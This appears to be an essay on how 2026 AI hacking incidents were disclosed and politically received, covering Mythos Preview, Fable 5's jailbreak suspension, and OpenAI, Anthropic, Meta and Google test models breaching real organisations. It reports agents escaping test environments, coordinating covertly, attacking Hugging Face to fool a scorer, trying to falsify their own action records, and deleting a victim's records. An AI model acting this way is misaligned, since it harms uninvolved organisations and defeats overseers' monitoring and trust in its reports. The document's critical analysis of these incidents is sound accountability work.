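Anthropic was more cautious in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was too capable at hacking for general release. It gave access to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix faults in widely used software before criminals and hostile governments had similar tools. Anthropic was repeating its argument from November, but with a restriction that gave defenders the model first. Keeping a model off the market costs money, which suggests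 that Anthropic believed its own warning, although the restriction was also excellent publicity.

Many in Washington were already suspicious of such warnings. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might just be trying to crush future competitors. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes his remark as part of a view then common among Trump officials that people greatly overstated what AI could do.

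Some people at Microsoft, which sells competing AI tools, also suspected exaggeration, even though the company was using Mythos to look for faults in its code. Techdirt describes a mid-May meeting where dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers discussed the project. Mythos was finding weaknesses faster than anything before it, and Microsoft was racing to fix them, but one engineer still asked whether the model lived up to Anthropic's "hype".

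The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran its own test of Mythos Preview, so its findings didn't depend on Anthropic's word. The model completed a simulated 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. An attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. The test included too few attempts to establish the 30% precisely, and on a real network a failed attempt might alert the defenders. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that Anthropic invented the danger to sell its product.

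The announcement was mainly about the risk that other people would misuse the model. The system card, a document that a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks, also described an incident closer to misalignment. Mythos Preview had got out of a test environment and onto the open internet, where it posted on public web pages without being told to. According to *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), an essay on why some incidents alarm policymakers and others don't, the incident drew little or no reaction from the press or policymakers. More than three months later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations during tests.

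### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic next released two models with the same underlying abilities: Mythos 5, for approved users, and Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards and was available to everyone. On 12 June the American government ordered the company to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it shut the models down for all customers.

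The government cited national security, fearing that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, or bypass their safeguards with cleverly written requests. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* reports that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak in Fable 5. The Commerce Department acted after warnings from Amazon and other companies. Amazon's motives are unclear because it both competes with Anthropic in AI models and is one of its largest investors.

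Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the order gave no details. Anthropic believed the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Other models on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair process set out in law. It argued that the standard behind the order would stop every developer from releasing anything new.

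Seven months earlier, Beaumont had made a similar objection to Anthropic's own report, saying that the hackers had used only off-the-shelf techniques. Now Anthropic was playing down a danger that someone else had reported. It had a fair reason to treat the two cases differently, because GTG-1002 had broken into real organisations and nobody had shown that the jailbreak had hurt anyone. But outsiders again had to rely on an interested party, this time for a description of evidence the government had not published.

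The order is also more consistent with a fear of foreigners than with a fear of the model. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, whom the order would not have affected if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. The administration may have had a more practical reason, since it already had the power to impose export controls, which apply to foreigners by design.

The government may have used the jailbreak as a pretext to act against a company it disliked. The two had been in conflict for months, and the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Amodei had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Those requests are slight evidence against a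 pretext, because they suggest that officials tried persuasion as well as force. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding.

The government soon backed down in return for promises. In late June it let about 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", as quoted in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. It planned a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for how serious a jailbreak is, which would at least give them an agreed standard before the next dispute.

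### Who tells the story

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that some of these events drew much more attention than others because a body with authority, usually the developer, said that they mattered. Its best example is the breach of the nine Mexican agencies, which ran from December 2025 to February 2026.

The Mexican breach did far more visible damage than GTG-1002. An attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to do roughly 75% of the work, and the victims included the national tax and elections authorities. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, including files on taxpayers, government employees and victims of domestic violence. In the state of Jalisco, the attacker also took control of the infrastructure that runs the government's computer systems.

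Claude also did most of the technical work in a break-in at a large Mexican water utility, according to the security firm Dragos. The attackers had not planned to target the equipment that controls the water, but Claude identified it as valuable and worked out a possible route to it. The attack never reached that equipment. This was still misuse, since people had directed Claude to break into the utility, but Claude widened the attack without instructions.

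Few people in American politics noticed the Mexico case. Anthropic had given GTG-1002 its own report and a public announcement, and that story reached front pages. Anthropic published no comparable alert about Mexico, and the details came from less well-known security firms. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* makes the same point about JadePuffer, a ransomware attacker that only a few specialist outlets covered. The security firm Sysdig described JadePuffer in July 2026 as apparently the first ransomware attacker to automate its attacks from start to finish.

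The comparison is only suggestive, because the two breaches differed in more than who announced them. American politicians could blame the Chinese state for GTG-1002, whereas the Mexican breach had foreign victims and no rival government to blame. An American committee would probably have shown less interest in the Mexican breach even if Anthropic had announced it as forcefully.

Mythos Preview is a better test because the same company reported both findings about it at the same time. Anthropic put the model's hacking skill at the centre of its announcement, and software companies hurried to fix their code. It described the escape deep in a 244-page system card, and hardly anyone reacted. Presentation probably explains part of the difference, but the hacking skill also gave companies something urgent to do, while the escape required no action from anyone outside Anthropic.

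The essay's explanation accounts better for which incidents get attention than for which ones lead to action. Even a prominent announcement may not lead to much. Anthropic did all it could to publicize the importance of GTG-1002, but by the new year people in Washington had largely moved on. The strongest government action in any of these cases followed a jailbreak that had caused no known harm. The government already had the power to act, so it didn't need to convince anyone that the jailbreak was important.

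If developers decide which incidents people hear about, they can choose the ones that suit them. A company can more easily announce an attack by a foreign state than a huge theft by an unknown attacker, because the theft invites questions about why the company's safeguards failed. Anthropic may have had a good reason for saying less about Mexico, such as a request from the victims, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

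### What the sceptics could have known

In November 2025 it was reasonable to doubt how much Claude had done, because Anthropic had published no technical traces and had exaggerated before. In 2024 its security chief, Jason Clinton, claimed that its Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities with "trivial prompting". According to The Stack, the security researcher Sean Heelan then showed that the model had apparently invented both the flaw in Clinton's example and its fix.

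The sceptics had some reasons to take the report seriously. Microsoft and OpenAI, which compete with Anthropic, had both reported state hackers using AI. Some objections came from misreading the figures. Anthropic said Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, but Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, asked why models would give attackers 90% of what they wanted when everyone else got refusals and hallucinations. The hackers got into only a handful of about 30 targets, and Claude hallucinated for them too.

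By the summer of 2026, the British test and the Mexican breach had made it much harder to doubt that AI could do most of the work in a serious attack. They didn't confirm the details of GTG-1002, and Beaumont's complaint about the missing traces was as valid as before. They also couldn't settle LeCun's complaint, because a company can profit from a warning whether or not it is true. Someone who rejected the warning because of Anthropic's motives had no way to discover that it was true. The Microsoft engineer who asked about the hype was in a better position because his company could run Mythos on its own code and see what it found.

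## The Hugging Face breach: one incident, several readings

Anthropic chose when to publish its two warnings, but OpenAI could not do so in July 2026, because Hugging Face announced that it had been breached before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Within days people were citing the breach as proof that AI was escaping human control, that OpenAI was badly run, that AI companies will use anything as advertising, and that American models have too many safeguards.

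### From the attack to the August reports

In early July OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well AI can attack software. In each task an agent has to exploit a weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI wanted to see the most its models could do, so it left off the safeguards that stop its public models from helping hackers. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got round both restrictions and, from 11 to 13 July, attacked Hugging Face.

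Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that AI agents ran from start to finish, with more than 17,000 recorded actions. The intruders reached some internal datasets and login credentials. By then Hugging Face had informed law enforcement, but it didn't know which model the attackers were using.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security alert flagged odd activity inside OpenAI, and on 20 July the company found evidence that its agents were responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, cites an August talk in which OpenAI said it had asked Hugging Face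 to revoke some credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them, and realised the connection to the attack.

OpenAI acknowledged its part in the breach on 21 July. Its statement (OpenAI, 2026) blamed a combination of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more capable unreleased model. It also said OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. That account was generous to OpenAI, since the alert came six days after the attack on Hugging Face and three days after Hugging Face had disclosed it publicly. A week later OpenAI added that the agents had also got into four accounts on other services.

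Two reports followed on 26 August, one by OpenAI and one by investigators from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to send each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from the unreleased model, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of it, according to a summary in Greenblatt (2026), which has the same title.

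### What the agents were after

In July OpenAI said that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test solutions, and most people repeated this. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, concluded that the agents did it mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task. They had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and inferred from it that a scorer would check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. For many of them this was impossible because their task had no solution, so the agents set out to fool the scorer.

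OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check the agents expected, so they could have passed with the flags they already had. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that the effort did not improve their scores, although it lists looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. The two accounts therefore differ somewhat in emphasis. Individual agents also had other reasons for joining, such as obtaining credentials that the group could share.

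This correction makes the incident more worrying, because the agents already had the answers and attacked a company to defeat the system that was supposed to catch cheating. They also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small, successful tests of this. However, the agents were trying to deceive a piece of software, and Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

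The transcripts in the August evidence also show that at least some of the agents understood what they were doing. In late July, an article in Fortune (2026) had concluded from Hugging Face's own investigation that the AI didn't know it was hacking. One agent reasoned that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused, then carried on when another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others called the attack unethical and left the message board.

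### Loss of control or bad management

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, called the breach a wake-up call about loss of control, because agents that no person was directing had caused real harm that nobody intended. Peter Wallich, formerly of the UK AI Security Institute, called it "a clear warning shot" about misalignment, which he said people had until recently dismissed as science fiction. Both spoke to Kahn and Forlini (2026) for *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*.

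Jake Williams, a security researcher at IANS Research, told the same reporters that he strongly suspected a control failure at OpenAI. He called the company's claim that its test environment was "highly isolated" either a cop-out or a marketing strategy. Many observers thought that by calling the incident "unprecedented", OpenAI was shifting the blame from its executives and engineers to its AI, according to *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026).

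OpenAI's August report supported much of this criticism. In late May, an internal team had already seen an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, heavy agent activity crashed an internal system. The people who dealt with the crash apparently didn't know about the message board, though they happened to wipe it when they rebuilt the system. Testing then resumed, and within days the agents had a new board.

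OpenAI already had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may overstate how well they would have worked, because OpenAI had by then used hindsight to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that running a model in the normal ChatGPT setup could make it over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests.

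These admissions are more credible because they were against OpenAI's interest, although it made them after state prosecutors had threatened to act against it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the missed signals, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) stressed the gaps in monitoring and governance.

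But an incident can involve both bad management and a loss of control. OpenAI left the safeguards off, but nobody there told the agents to organise themselves and attack another company. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the others. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. The problem would have been much smaller if the models had been less capable, and careful management might have prevented it altogether.

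The August reports therefore rule out only the extreme version of each reading. It isn't plausible for OpenAI to claim that nobody could have seen the breach coming, or for its critics to call it an ordinary security lapse that happened to involve AI. OpenAI now accepts both points, calling the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world and saying it should have responded earlier.

The independent investigation was narrow in scope. OpenAI set its dates, and virtually all the data came from 7 to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and June. The investigation also did not assess the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or response, so the best evidence about the company's management is its own account. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the investigators said it had removed nothing else important to their conclusions without the report saying so. They had six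 days on OpenAI's premises and far too many transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable.

The investigators took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to AI models. They also admitted worrying that a report like theirs might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and said this had influenced some judgement calls in drafting and editing, though not their conclusions. That is probably a reason to give the report a little less weight, though they deserve credit for disclosing it. Forlini noticed that OpenAI's own report doesn't include the prompt the agents received, so outsiders can't judge how far OpenAI's instructions pushed the agents towards extreme measures.

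### The advertising theory

As with Anthropic's warnings, some people thought OpenAI was showing off, and there was some basis for this. Its July statement referred to "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and ended by encouraging other organisations to apply for access to its models for defence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington that week to push for a quick rollout of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*. Kahn and Forlini described the claim that a model had hacked a company on its own as both an alarming admission and a subtle brag.

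Vinh Nguyen, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who spent decades in American national security, told Hendrix that no lab would want such an incident. He recalled that many security specialists had thought Mythos was hype until they rushed to check and found the danger was real.

Nguyen was right to reject the theory in its strong form. Hugging Face detected the attack and published its findings without knowing whose model was responsible, so OpenAI can't have invented the story. A weaker version, that OpenAI described a real embarrassment in flattering language, is compatible with every other reading and fits the July statement well. It fits the August report less well, because by then OpenAI had paused some training and was admitting to failures that a company would leave out of an advertisement.

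### The Chinese model that helped

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, using their developers' online services. This meant submitting real attack commands, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days. Because the model ran on Hugging Face's own computers, the company didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the logs to an outside provider.

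David Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, immediately concluded that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quoted him on 20 July, the day before the public learned that the attackers were American models with some of their safeguards switched off.

Sacks was right that the safeguards had got in the defenders' way, but he left out the part of the story that is a fairly good argument for safeguards. Hugging Face itself had written that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". OpenAI also brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives approved defenders greater access to the cyber abilities of OpenAI's models, which can reduce refusals without removing the limits for everyone.

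Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued instead that defenders need open models because they can use these "without asking anyone's permission". His business is built on such models and he had long opposed restricting them, so his argument was predictable. It is still better than Sacks's, because a programme for approved defenders only partly addresses it. A company would have to join before an attack, and it would still have to send sensitive data to an outside provider.

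Delangue said OpenAI had no malicious intent, and he contributed a friendly quotation to its statement acknowledging the breach. By 25 July, however, he was asking OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study and to provide $100 million in computing power for building cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026).

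Others used the same episode to support conflicting policies. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University wanted the United States to support open models that could compete with China's, so that American companies wouldn't depend on Chinese ones. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, pointed out that a ban on Chinese models would have deprived an American company of the tool it used to defend itself. He accepted that such models could contain hidden flaws, but objected to judging a model's effect on security by its country of origin. Robert Trager of Oxford University expected governments to restrict open models. He thought they would then owe people protection, because "disarming people creates an obligation to defend them".

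Specialists told Axios they worried that open models, especially Chinese ones, could repeat the attack within months. One called it trivial to strip the safeguards from a model that anyone can download. Nguyen thought criminals would benefit before defenders did, because a criminal needs only one way in while a defender has to protect everything. The August reports don't settle this argument because they cover why the agents attacked, not which tools a victim needs. OpenAI did warn that open-source models would soon have comparable abilities. That is probably true, but the warning also serves OpenAI's commercial interests, since it mostly sells closed models.

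Hugging Face's choice of GLM-5.2 also suited the case for openness that the Chinese government was already making abroad. Around the time of the disclosures, Xi Jinping became the first top Chinese leader to give the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He spoke in favour of openness, though some people had expected limits on exports of Chinese models. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford University, told Hendrix that China was presenting itself as the open alternative to American companies, especially for poorer countries. He added that China already led in one respect, because no American developer offered a model near the frontier that a company could run privately on its own machines. He was not confident that the openness would last, because Chinese policy also requires technology to be "secure and controllable".

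Webster and Nguyen both saw a shared interest in keeping such tools from criminals. But Nguyen, who had worked on cyber talks between the two governments for more than a decade, said trust was very low. He said only a major incident, such as an attack on the global financial system, would force them to agree. The Hugging Face breach had an American culprit and an American victim, so it was a poor test of his prediction.

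### The first response in Washington

The White House said it was monitoring the situation, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, received a briefing, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. President Trump said he was looking at controls on AI. His administration had already announced in June that it would ask developers to submit models with advanced hacking abilities for voluntary tests, but it had not yet explained how the tests would work.

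Members of Congress were more direct. In a letter of 31 July, the Republican Andy Ogles and the Democrat Delia Ramirez, who head the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, asked Altman for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They questioned how rigorously OpenAI secured and monitored its tests, and why it had failed to detect the attack as it happened. They also mentioned that safeguards can hinder defenders.

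The same committee had been much kinder to Anthropic in 2025. This time it had no foreign state to blame, and it asked about OpenAI's own conduct. The change is reasonable, because Anthropic's users had deceived the company, while OpenAI's agents had attacked with no user involved.

The harshest letter came from fifteen Republican state attorneys general. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen colleagues accused OpenAI of "unprecedented and alarming misconduct" that might have broken state and federal law. They told it to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers, and stop tests that prompt models to carry out advanced attacks until it could show it could run them safely. Stopping these tests would leave OpenAI knowing less about how dangerous its models are. The letter also repeated the mistaken early account that the agents were looking for an answer key, but this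 hardly affects the attorneys general's case, since breaking into a company is unauthorised whatever the reason.

A week later Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led 28 members of Congress in sending another letter, in which they asked about possible negligence. They posed more than 23 questions and demanded the incident logs, according to *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Casar had already called for mandatory independent testing and disclosure of security incidents, and for international cooperation.

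Trump also drew criticism from both sides. Steve Bannon, his former adviser, said that the companies' relationship with White House staff was "too cozy" and that the country needed at least rudimentary regulation. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, said Trump had been absent because he thought the billionaires who own AI companies were on his side. The Straits Times' *Trump's tech ties come under bipartisan fire after AI agents go rogue* reports that technology companies and their executives donated more than $300 million to Trump's 2024 campaign and an allied political committee. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to that committee in 2025.

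Both men were, to some extent, using the breach in other political fights. Wyden also brought up Trump's attempts to block state AI laws and to remove Anthropic's limits on the use of its models, neither of which involved Hugging Face. Bannon was attacking Silicon Valley's influence within his own movement. They may still have been right about the donations and sincere about the danger, but their responses suggest that quarrels within or between the parties can make politicians take an incident more seriously. The Republican attorneys general were asserting the powers of their states while a Republican president was trying to get Congress to curtail state regulation of AI.

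*What Makes a Warning Shot?* offers two further reasons why this breach got politicians' attention when earlier ones had not. It made a good story because science fiction seemed to be coming true, and OpenAI's models had shown more serious hacking ability than the models in similar incidents that Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards. OpenAI also could not have let the incident pass as quietly as the escape of Mythos Preview did, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the breach.

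The critics in both parties agreed that OpenAI or the White House had done too little, but they did not agree on a remedy. Bannon wanted some form of regulator, Casar wanted mandatory testing, and the attorneys general relied on existing laws. The critics also still depended on OpenAI for much of the evidence. On 2 September the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) said that OpenAI had replied without releasing the logs, and that Casar was "deeply concerned about the limited scope" of the investigation.

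## What AI companies did with evidence against their own models

After OpenAI admitted on 21 July 2026 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, every other frontier developer had a reason to check its own records. But a search might turn up something embarrassing, and a company that didn't search could go on treating the breach as OpenAI's problem. Anthropic searched and published what it found nine days later. Meta and Google confirmed their own breaches only after journalists heard about them. OpenAI found another intrusion, into an Australian government website, and took about a month to tell the government.

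### Anthropic's two accounts

Anthropic started reviewing its hacking tests on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems in six of 141,006 test runs, and that three organisations were affected in all. The tests came from Irregular, an outside firm that several developers use. In each test, Claude was asked to retrieve hidden data from a fictional company and told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

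The three models differed in how they handled the possibility that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as the fictional one, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. It had considered whether this would be a real attack, but concluded that the internet it could see was simulated. An unreleased research model broke into a third company but stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

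Anthropic identified the incidents on 24 July and began contacting the victims on 27 July. By 30 July it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. In a report published that day, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to misalignment (the harness is the software around a model during a test). It also said that in OpenAI's incidents the models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out, whereas Claude had used an open connection, and Anthropic's newest model had stopped by itself. These differences were real, but Anthropic was comparing its own models with a competitor's, and the comparison favored its own.

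In September Anthropic withdrew this reading, saying it had relied too heavily on the models' written reasoning as evidence of what they believed. Its researchers had since restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with edited evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, which saw single results without the preceding history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the models had shown two kinds of misalignment, which it called biased reasoning and recklessness.

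The research model had stopped its attack, but when Anthropic reran the transcript, the model continued most of the time, so stopping may have been luck. The September account also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records belonging to its victim, which the July report had not mentioned.

Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. The first search had missed it, and staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, the research group that had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as bad. METR agreed to investigate all four incidents over at least eight weeks, with access to records from outside the period of the breaches and to employees who could share confidential information. These terms were much better than those OpenAI had given its outside investigators.

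A company's retraction of an account that favoured it deserves some extra credence, because it goes against the company's interest. However, Anthropic cited the findings as a reason to slow the development of frontier AI, which its chief executive was publicly advocating that month. Someone who already suspected Anthropic of frightening people for its own ends could see this as more of the same. But Anthropic could have argued for a slowdown without admitting that its pre-release tests had failed to reveal the problem, or that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor too.

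### Meta and Google

The next case involved Meta. Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, Mann reported in The Information, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, that Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Fortune (2026) credits this article with breaking the story, which Meta then confirmed. In a statement on 5 August, Meta attributed the breach to "a misconfiguration by Irregular, an independent testing company Meta uses", as quoted by Willison (2026) in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Meta also said the model had acted much as other companies' models had. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called the statement "very brief and vague".

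The misconfiguration explains how Meta's model reached the internet, but not why it attacked a company once there. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also played down the models' role. It admitted that the firm had failed to notice that a fictional company's name matched a real domain, and argued that the incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model, since the real site was poorly protected and most frontier models could have broken in.

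This is a fair point about ability, but Anthropic's later experiments suggest that it is wrong about behaviour. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer Claude models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic warned that its test setup made these figures uncertain, but a gap that large suggests training affects what a model does when somebody leaves a connection open.

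Google took the longest to tell the public. Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, also during Irregular's tests, by guessing a password in one case and using exposed login details in the others. *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, in The Business Times, reports that Irregular informed the developers concerned in late July. Google told the three companies and the federal authorities, but it didn't tell the public until 18 September, after questions from The Wall Street Journal. That was about seven weeks after Google found out, though the headline of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests, and Google kept it quiet* (2026) says Google kept quiet "for months".

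*Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) reports that Google did not disclose the breaches because it did not consider them misalignment and thought they had caused no harm. Google stressed that Gemini had stopped each time. *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* (Gulf News) adds that Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers find security flaws and report them to the company concerned.

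The comparison to bug bounties is weak, because a company that offers a bounty invites people to look for flaws, and these three companies had invited nobody. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, also said the breaches showed the importance of training powerful models to act responsibly. It is hard to see how they showed this if the model had nothing to do with the problem. Anthropic had by then reported that its own model might have stopped by luck, so Google's three examples of Gemini stopping are only modestly reassuring.

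Irregular could have corrected the public's impression that only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were affected. In August it wrote that it had timed its account to follow "public comments from all relevant customers", but Google was a relevant customer and had made no public comment. The Record reported that Irregular had earlier declined to say whether there were incidents beyond those the three companies had announced. Confidentiality is normal in such work, because testing firms need the trust of the developers that hire them. But it meant that the only organisation that knew about all the breaches left each developer to decide what the public would hear.

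### The Medicare portal

The other intrusion by an OpenAI model happened on 18 June, when an unreleased model collecting information about Australian public health spending got into non-public parts of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. The files contained general statistics, and OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records. OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August, while checking its training records after the Hugging Face breach.

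Documents released to the Australian parliament on 23 November show that OpenAI had a record of the access by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI notified the Australian government 29 days later, on 10 September, by writing to an email address that anyone could find. The message took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay, but the government should have taken less than nine days to pass on an email about an American company's AI breaking into one of its systems.

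The company had an earlier chance to tell the government. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Altman about a week before the formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Either Altman had not heard about a finding that was already three weeks old, which would suggest disorder, or he had and the government still had to wait for the email, which would suggest concealment.

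Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September, while Xi Jinping was visiting Washington for talks with President Trump that included AI. Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI* that Albanese was angry at the delay. TechSpot had noted a few days earlier that none of the four companies had publicly apologised for its breaches. On 29 September, OpenAI apologised and promised a task force in Australia to prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

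Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the apology on 6 October before a parliamentary inquiry that Altman had declined to attend. "Our response here was not good enough," he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. He promised that OpenAI would tell affected parties immediately, even if it had only partial information, and would review its agents' test activity back to November 2025.

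Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) notes that OpenAI's review of its agents' activity had already led it to tell Australia about a sixth government site, and that OpenAI put the cost of the review at more than $500,000 a day. That is a small sum for a company of its size, but it may help explain why a developer would rather not investigate. At the same hearing, Anthropic said that a search of its transcripts had found no unauthorised activity on Australian government systems.

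The Australian government ordered a rapid review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November. Companies will have to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour within a set time, and those that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. A new regulator will test models independently and be able to fine developers. The government will also consider a "failure to prevent" offence. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* explains that this would apply when a model does harm and its company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded".

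Most of this was still a plan, since the government intended to introduce its bill in 2027. OpenAI was not expected to face consequences for the Medicare breach, which Albanese called minor. HeadTopics reports that the agent had broken no current law, but the police had not investigated, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

Australia had some reason to use the breach against these companies, because it had other disputes with them. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* mentions that Australia had refused to exempt OpenAI and Anthropic from copyright law. But Australia also wanted American AI companies to invest in the country, and Marles said that it could not run away from the technology. The recommendations mostly fit the actual failure, which was that OpenAI could decide for itself when to tell anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic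 both told parliament they would welcome a duty to report.

### Pauses and withheld models

Several companies voluntarily took on burdens, although the evidence so far suggests that companies admit little more than they must.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and learns from a score. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September it said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Press Trust of India connected this decision to an agent that had got round internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press connected it to earlier cases in which agents had probed American government sites.

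Days later OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship model. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). Shelving it probably cost more than a two-week pause, since customers can go to a competitor in the meantime. It may also have been ordinary quality control. An agent that does things its user hasn't authorised is a faulty product, and releasing it in the same month as a parliamentary inquiry into that fault would also have been commercially reckless. OpenAI's delayed share offering is even weaker evidence, because companies put off offerings for many reasons and buyers would want to know how the investigations end.

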